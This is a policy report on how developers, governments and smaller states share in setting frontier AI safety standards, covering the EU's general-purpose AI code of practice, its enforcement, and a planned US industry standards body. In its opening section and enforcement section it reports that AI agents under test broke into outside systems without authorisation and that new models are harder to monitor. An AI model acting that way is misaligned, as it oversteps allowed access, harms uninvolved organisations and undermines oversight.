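# How companies, governments and smaller AI hub states share in setting frontier AI safety standards

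## What a frontier AI safety standard is and who takes part in making one

A frontier AI safety standard is an agreed statement of what a developer must test, report or safeguard in one of the most capable AI models of its time. Some of these standards are legally binding, and others are voluntary company commitments. Developers, legislatures, government testing institutes, private evaluators, standards committees and groups of states all help set them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their frontier models, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and much of the related law dates only from 2025 and 2026.

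Which models count as "frontier" changes as the technology advances, so rule-makers have to choose where to draw the line. One way is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 reserves the term "frontier model" for those above 10²⁶, ten times as many. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, instead defines frontier AI by what the systems can do, and includes specialised models and the agents that developers build on them. A numerical threshold is easy to check but goes out of date, whereas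 a definition based on capability can still apply as the technology advances but requires someone to measure that capability, and who should do so is disputed.

Demand for standards rose in 2026, when several developers disclosed that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools and little human intervention, had entered outside systems without authorisation while being tested. In July OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, each published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests; the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, as Schwab and colleagues note. An OpenAI agent compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to The Straits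 Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). A rule that applies only from release may not cover such events, because they happen during testing. They also harm organisations that never agreed to take part, some of them in other countries. By late September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of their own technology, and ministers in countries with no frontier developer were asking for common rules on evaluation and incident reporting.

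### Four kinds of rule

Four kinds of document can include a requirement that someone other than the developer test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The requirement means something different in each.

A safety standard set by voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that seven companies promised in 2023 to carry out "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work. It sets no minimum for the experts' part, so a company could keep the promise with a long examination by a sceptical laboratory or a short one by a contractor it likes. The full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, covers only models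 more powerful than any released at the time, and the companies meant it to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were also voluntary promises.

A code of practice is a detailed document, written with outside participants, that shows companies one way to meet a legal duty. The main example is the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which independent experts prepared and which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a voluntary tool. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't sign must still show by other adequate means that it meets its legal duty, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. According to an unofficial summary, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must bring in independent external evaluators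 to test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or unless they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

Technical standards fix terms, methods and measurements so that different organisations do the same job in the same way. Carmakers, for example, have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Frontier AI had no equivalent in March 2026, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Such a standard could specify how much access testers get, which tasks they run and how often, what training their staff need, and how they report uncertainty. It need not set a failing score. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a provider who looks up how accurate an agent must be under the EU's AI Act and finds metrics and advice on method, but no threshold at which the agent is accurate enough to sell, so the provider has to set one.

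A law could bar developers from releasing a frontier model until an approved outsider has tested it. Illinois goes further than California or New York on outside scrutiny but does not require this. Its 2026 act requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before deployment, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the report must give the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, which is a lighter duty than having to let them test. From 2028 the developer must also hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the act's rules on safety frameworks, according to the statutory text quoted by DLA Piper (2026). The audit checks procedure, and a model may be on the market for months before it happens. In Congress, several bipartisan bills would require evaluation before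 deployment, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules.

Binding standards are the rarest kind. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law as of 30 July 2026. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their models.

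### Five tasks

It is common to ask who "sets" a standard, as if one body did it. The work is easier to follow in five pieces. The division is a working one, made for comparing cases:

1. Proposing the subject, that is, getting people to accept that outside testing (say) needs a rule.
2. Writing the text.
3. Approving it, by a vote, a signature or an official decision.
4. Checking whether developers comply.
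5. Acting on a breach, with anything from a published criticism to a fine or a ban on release.

A body can play a major part in one task and no part in the others. For the EU code, legislators created the duty, independent experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, confirmed that it was adequate. A government that signs a declaration others drafted performs only the third task.

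Most arrangements are weak at checking whether developers meet a standard and at acting on the results. Companies know their own testing best, and outsiders cannot easily tell from a corporate statement whether the safeguards are in place, as the World Internet Conference points out. Its assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 40 percent had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits at the end of August 2026. The assessment relied on public documents, so it may miss work that governments have not disclosed. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found had no power to act on its findings. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, drawing on earlier work on internal audit, notes that developers have a reason to comply only superficially because stopping development is expensive.

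### The participants and their interests

Developers contribute what only they know about how they trained a model, what it did in testing and which safeguards slow it down. In return they can gain public trust and predictable rules, but they disagree on what those rules should be. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five large American companies. Anthropic wants an agency that can test a frontier model and block its release. Google would have developers certify themselves to a body that industry pays for and government supervises. OpenAI would build up the existing federal testing centre but leaves open whether the centre could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release.

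The leading AI companies may also gain commercially from safety rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, said in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many in the industry hold their views on safety sincerely. He added that the leading American companies are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of which are Chinese. An expensive testing rule could hurt those rivals more than the leading companies, which is a reason for someone other than those companies to write it, even if the rule itself is good.

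Governments contribute legal authority. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that they can regulate markets, control inputs such as advanced chips and impose costs, but that private firms decide what to build and when to release it. Governments stand to gain security at home and, in democracies, the approval of voters. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that means slower development, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

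AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, give officials their own technical staff. In exchange for their work, the institutes get access to unreleased models. Private evaluators offer similar skills from outside government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving them deep, secure access to confidential information, partly so that society does not depend on governments alone for expertise. Every rule that requires an audit also creates customers for auditors, and the World Internet Conference asks evaluation bodies to explain their conflicts of interest and the limits of their conclusions.

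Standards bodies supply a procedure for reaching agreement and a text that people in different countries can use, and they benefit when that text is widely adopted. Some of their readers never work directly with a model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes standards as a way to turn technical risk into financial risk that insurers, investors and buyers can price, and warns against disclosure rules that weigh too heavily on small firms. Civil society groups report harm from actual use and speak for people whom the other participants may forget. In return they seek a say in the text, and they sometimes get it. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a comment by the non-profit Partnership on AI, credits feedback on earlier drafts with widening the code's list of risks to include risks to fundamental rights.

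### For and against a crowded table

The case for wide participation starts with developers, because a testing rule written without their expertise may require something impossible or trivial. But developers don't carry most of the risk. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the material can then appear in any country the model reaches. Rules also need to be accepted across borders, because a developer can serve a country from abroad. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told a conference in September 2026 that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should begin and how to report incidents.

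The drawback is delay. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article by a defence and technology adviser, describes the United Nations group of experts on cyber security, which first met in 2004. The group produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015, deadlocked soon afterwards, and has led to a permanent mechanism that still binds nobody. AI capabilities shift every few months, so a decade is far too long. But the writer also concludes from this history that norms hold only when the main adversaries take part in the talks, which is a reason to include them despite the delay.

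Negotiation also dilutes a standard, as each participant bargains away the words it dislikes. The first draft of the EU code had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final code, if the unofficial summary is right, exempts some of them. This suggests dilution but doesn't prove it, because "sufficient" was already a loose word and the exemption for signatories that cannot find a qualified evaluator may reflect a real shortage of evaluators.

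Regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, is the most serious objection to involving developers because it arises from the best reason to involve them, their expertise. Policymakers who know that they lack expertise go to those who have it, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes, and in AI those are the dominant firms. Excluding these firms would mean losing their knowledge. Adding more participants helps only if the newcomers have expertise and access of their own; otherwise a long list of participants hides the fact that one of them did the drafting. It probably makes sense to treat the tasks differently, since developers have much to offer in writing a test but should have very little say in whether they passed it.

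### Smaller AI hub states

This report uses "smaller AI hub state" as a working term for a country with a small population or market that hosts notable AI firms, computing, research or testing but no leading frontier developer. The term has no legal standing. The closest term in the literature is the "AI middle-power" of Schwab and colleagues, which means a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others use the models through its market, regional weight or regulation. They count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model above the Californian threshold, which excludes Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Their twenty jurisdictions include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but also Germany, Japan and India, whose markets any developer would be reluctant to lose. This report's term is narrower because it also requires a small population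 or market. Singapore, the Emirates, Norway and Finland fit it, though Finland is also part of the EU's much larger market.

Such a state cannot license the developer or inspect its operations in its home country, but it can have influence in other ways. One is through its position between larger powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that a capable country with ties to both the United States and China can take part in standard-setting and align selectively with each. Expertise is another source of influence, since a good test method is useful whatever the size of the country that devised it. A state can also gain influence by providing a trusted venue. Tan compared Singapore's prospects in AI with its rise as a financial centre, which depended far more on foreign firms' confidence in operating there than on the size of the home market.

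Computing power seems to be a smaller hub state's strongest source of leverage, but it may also be the least secure. The United States and China control about ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and a supplier state can attach conditions to access or withdraw it. The United Arab Emirates accepted such conditions in its partnership with the United States. Market access gives a small country some leverage over what companies sell there, but a developer can choose not to sell there at all.

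The remaining ways to take part are voting and signing. In a committee that gives each member country one vote, a small country's vote counts as much as a large one's. Signatures are easier to collect, but their value is harder to judge. On 16 November 2026 the Emirates joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI systems. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, takes this as a sign that the country is thinking seriously about regulation. That may be right, but a signature is evidence that a country approves of a text, and gives little indication of who chose the wording.

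## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Article 53 covers all such providers, with some exemptions for open-source models. They must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, those that carry systemic risk. They must evaluate these models (including by adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the machines they run on.

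The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out, it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying how, so neither companies nor regulators can be sure what counts as compliance. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate a code of practice. The European Commission (2024) told prospective participants that providers should be able to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, at least until European technical standards exist.

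The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, while models already on the market had until August 2027, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies had a code explaining these duties, but no regulator could fine them for breaches until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand commenters

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, and the work began that September. Of the four working groups, one covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern it internally. According to the European Commission's account of the process, the AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The chairs and vice-chairs,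 thirteen in all according to Euronews (2025), wrote the text.

The other participants could comment on the code. The European Commission puts the number of stakeholders at around 1,000, including representatives of member states and observers from inside and outside Europe. The Partnership on AI, which took part, also lists model developers, safety experts, academics and civil society organisations. Verfassungsblog puts the number at more than 1,400. Both figures count people who were allowed to comment, and most of them had few chances to do so. In the working group meetings, participants could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions through interactive polls. They could also send written comments after each draft.

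The timetable was tight. The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave participants until noon on 28 November to respond in writing. A second draft followed in December, with comments due by 15 January. In the opening statement of the Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that the short interval had led them to concentrate on clarifications, essential details and "refining our approach to proportionality". The third draft came out in March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. In the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. They missed the planned publication date in May, and the final text appeared on 10 July, three weeks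 before the duties took effect.

The code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

### The complaint about privileged access

Besides the working groups, the Commission's notes on the second and third drafts mention "Provider Workshops", separate meetings for the companies whose models the code would cover. Such meetings are useful because only a developer can say whether a proposed test would fit into its training schedule. But they also gave these companies extra access to the drafting process.

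In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, published an investigation into this access. Drawing on interviews and companies' lobbying papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews reported. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

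In June the groups took a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) adds that, by the groups' account, the Commission had not answered their April criticism. At the end of the month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a handful of leading American companies privileged access during the last stage of drafting.

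EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had watered down the code, Dawn reported in July. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describing the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". The chairs had already defended their method in the third draft, writing that they tried to keep the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

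The charge of unequal access is well supported, because the Commission's own documents record the separate workshops, and the officials' denial concerns the code's content, not who met its drafters. Whether that access weakened the text is harder to establish. Meta's paper proves that the company lobbied, but its refusal to sign that July suggests it did not get what it wanted. The code could still have been weakened considerably in negotiation and remained too strict for Meta. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed, and the technical knowledge it demanded, a barrier to taking part. Even without favouritism, assessing a proposal on model evaluation in two weeks is much harder for a small charity than for a company with a policy department in Brussels.

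### What happened to the outside-testing requirement

The code's drafters added the requirement for external evaluation. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges a provider to evaluate a model with systemic risk and to conduct adversarial testing, but it does not require anyone from outside the company to do this. The Act's preamble mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

The first draft already went further than the law, with a loosely worded call for "sufficient" independent testing. The second draft added the chairs' work on proportionality, the idea that the burden of a duty should fit the provider and the risk. Meta called this second version overreach.

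The final text made external evaluation the default, according to the unofficial summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, with exemptions for "similarly safe" models and for cases when no qualified evaluator is available. This is firmer than the first draft in one respect, since a company now needs a specific reason to skip outside testing. But the exemption for similarly safe models makes it weaker in another, because developers release new versions every few months and can often argue that the latest is about as safe as its predecessor. The provider is also best placed to make that argument, because it holds the test results.

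The public record of who asked for each exemption is incomplete. Participants commented on the later drafts through surveys that the AI Office shared only with them. Companies had an obvious interest in both exemptions, and the investigation by the two campaign groups makes corporate influence plausible, but nothing in the published drafts links either exemption to a particular company.

The Commission's description of this requirement has since made it more important. In November 2026 Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges companies to use external experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Strictly, the obligation to use outsiders comes from the code. If the Commission treats outside testing as part of the proper evaluation required by Article 55, it may apply the code's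 requirement even to companies that refused to sign. Those companies could challenge this in the EU's courts, and they would have a case based on the article's wording.

### How Ireland and Estonia take part

Member states' formal role came at the approval stage. Article 56, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish their conclusion. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, and the Board made a separate assessment. Article 56 also lets the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" by a formal act. In September 2026 the Commission still described this code as voluntary.

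The AI Board is a committee with one senior representative from each of the 27 member states. The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) give each state one vote. Members aim for consensus, but any of them can call for a formal vote, which a simple majority decides. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, therefore has as much voting power as Germany, and fourteen small states could in principle outvote all the large ones. This gives small states more weight than they have in the Council, where population affects the result when ministers vote on most laws.

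The Board has a limited, advisory role. The Commission's AI Office has no vote, but it convenes the meetings, prepares the agenda with the chair, writes the minutes and chairs nearly all the detailed work in sub-groups. At the start, national representatives significantly amended the draft procedures to try to reduce the Commission's influence, according to internal documents cited in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board's procedures, structure* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Under the rules they adopted, three states acting together can request an agenda item. Members normally receive documents a week before a meeting, which is enough time for a ministry with its own AI specialists but rather little for one without them.

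Ireland and Estonia both attended the Board's meeting of 24 March 2025, when the chairs were still writing the code, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). Members welcomed recent changes in the third draft, but several wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The AI Office arranged to present and discuss the draft with them on 3 April, four days after written comments from the wider group of participants had closed. Member states had other chances to give their views, since the chairs had reported to an earlier Board meeting, member state representatives sat in the working groups, and three more months passed before the final text. Still, governments whose approval the code needed were complaining at a late stage about too little consultation. The minutes don't attribute remarks to countries, so it is unclear what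 changes, if any, Ireland or Estonia wanted.

A small state can also chair the Board. Under the 2024 rules the position rotated every six months, beginning with Hungary, Poland and Denmark. Cyprus chaired in March 2026 (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). Ireland chaired on 18 November, when members endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair to a two-year term (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Small states will no longer get a turn automatically, but an official from a state such as Estonia or Ireland who wins the election will serve four times as long.

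Finland, as an EU member, has a vote on the Board. Norway, which applies much EU market law without being a member, sits on it as an observer, along with Iceland and Liechtenstein. Norway's representatives may join the discussion but not vote, and the chair can exclude observers from part of a meeting if members ask.

Hosting AI companies gives a member state no extra authority over their models. In data protection, by contrast, Ireland's regulator leads on many American technology firms because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities. This spares small regulators a task that few could staff, but it also means Ireland influences frontier models through the Board, where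 it has one vote among 27.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Names are both added to the list and removed from it. Accexible, for example, was on the April 2026 version but was missing by September. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach on safety, because many are small European firms to which the Safety and Security chapter is unlikely to apply. Gaining or losing one company like OpenAI would matter more than gaining or losing ten of these firms.

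Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). His objection about scope had some basis in the case of external evaluation. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of "overreach", TechInformed reported, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories in August 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were still absent in September 2026.

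Signing brings a continuing role as well as a lighter burden of proof. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work towards applying the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could add to what companies learn from tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Discussions like this determine much of what a code means in practice, so companies that signed can help to settle what "similarly safe" requires long after the thousand commenters' role has ended.

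### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

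The AI Office used the mildest of these powers within the month, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with it. Each request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

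Over the summer, AI agents had entered outside systems during tests, which made the safety questions urgent. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

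It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so some specialists think the Act does not apply, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official argued instead that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes sense as policy, because a test that reaches other people's computers is no longer an internal matter. But it stretches an exemption that legislators probably wrote with well-contained laboratories in mind, and no court has ruled on it.

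Virkkunen said that every company had answered the Commission's August requests by early November and that officials were analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

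Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires. She thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Larger fines would not fix this, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

As of October 2026 the Commission had announced no finding of a breach and no penalty, and in late November it was still collecting information. That month three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking that the Commission be ready to move from information requests to its own evaluations, and then to fines or removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers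 tell it, for example about evaluation results and the computing power they use, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations.

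## The self-regulatory body planned by American AI companies

The European Commission organised the drafting of the EU's code, and developers were among the many parties it consulted. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write standards through their own self-regulatory organisation, a body that sets and enforces rules for the members of an industry. Only some such organisations answer to a government agency. The first version of the American plan, from July 2026, included federal oversight, but the version that journalists described in September did not.

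The companies already had a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) says it was to advance safety research, improve technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. Other developers could join if they developed and deployed frontier models, as the Forum defined them, and showed a strong commitment to safety, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The founders thus decided who counted as a frontier developer. The Forum now describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices, supports the development of standards, advances research and helps share information. Its stated mandates do not include inspecting or penalising members.

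### From an essay to a Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI that would operate under federal oversight and get most of its money from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

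The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standardised tests of ability, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. The developer would share such a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyber security and biology. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help on matters of national security. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release on the American market.

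Hassabis expected the body to design its early tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not tune their models to pass. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) leads with. The review period of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model a week before release would still comply. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains that a 2026 presidential order sets the same maximum for the access that developers are asked to give the government.

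Other technology executives mostly welcomed the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, previously President Trump's chief AI adviser and an opponent of licensing, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an industry body of this kind, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

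The federal version then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations may be true, since *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. 李 writes that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If so, the lack of oversight in the later plan was only partly the companies' choice.

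The companies have confirmed little. On 12 September Hassabis referred in a public post to "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

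The details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. Its first report, *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, said that the three companies had been talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination. On 24 September, its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they intended to proceed "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

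According to these sources, as 李 summarises them, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. If she took the post, METR might need accreditation from a body she advised.

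As of 4 December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a set of rules, although the reported launch period had not yet passed. By then, their leaders were asking for more than an industry body. On 30 November, Amodei published an essay proposing that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and that officials be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. He argued that only a legal mandate would make every company comply, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Neither position rules out a Standards Authority, but Amodei's implies that one could not make every company comply on its own.

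### How FINRA works

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA has authority over them because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that dislikes its rules cannot resign and carry on trading.

FINRA writes rules for its members, but most new rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect. It also enforces federal securities laws. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes how FINRA's examiners inspect firms and its staff monitor the markets for manipulation and insider trading and license individual brokers. When FINRA finds a breach, it can impose a fine, suspend a broker or expel a firm. The member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members' fees fund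 this work, but governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry on FINRA's board.

The AI proposals reproduce this arrangement only in part:

| Feature of FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Voluntary at first; testing later a condition of US release | Undecided |
| Government approval of rules | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None planned |
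| Examinations | Tests of models before release | Support for outside testers; the Authority's own role undecided |
| Fines and expulsion | No fines; later, a failing model could not enter the US market | Not set out |
| Majority of public board members | Independent experts and open-source representatives, in no stated proportion | Undecided |
| Industry funding | Yes, for most of the budget | Not set out |

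The one real penalty in Hassabis's proposal was exclusion from the American market, which only a government can impose. By going ahead without the government, the companies have dropped that penalty, at least for now. A company that received a bad result from the Authority could reject the finding or leave. Doing so would hurt its reputation, which might be enough to deter a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but a company that never joined would not face even that damage.

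The federal government could not easily give the planned AI body legal powers and supervise it. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That authority covers the securities industry, so an equivalent for AI would probably need an act of Congress. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and a government agency oversees and approves what it does.

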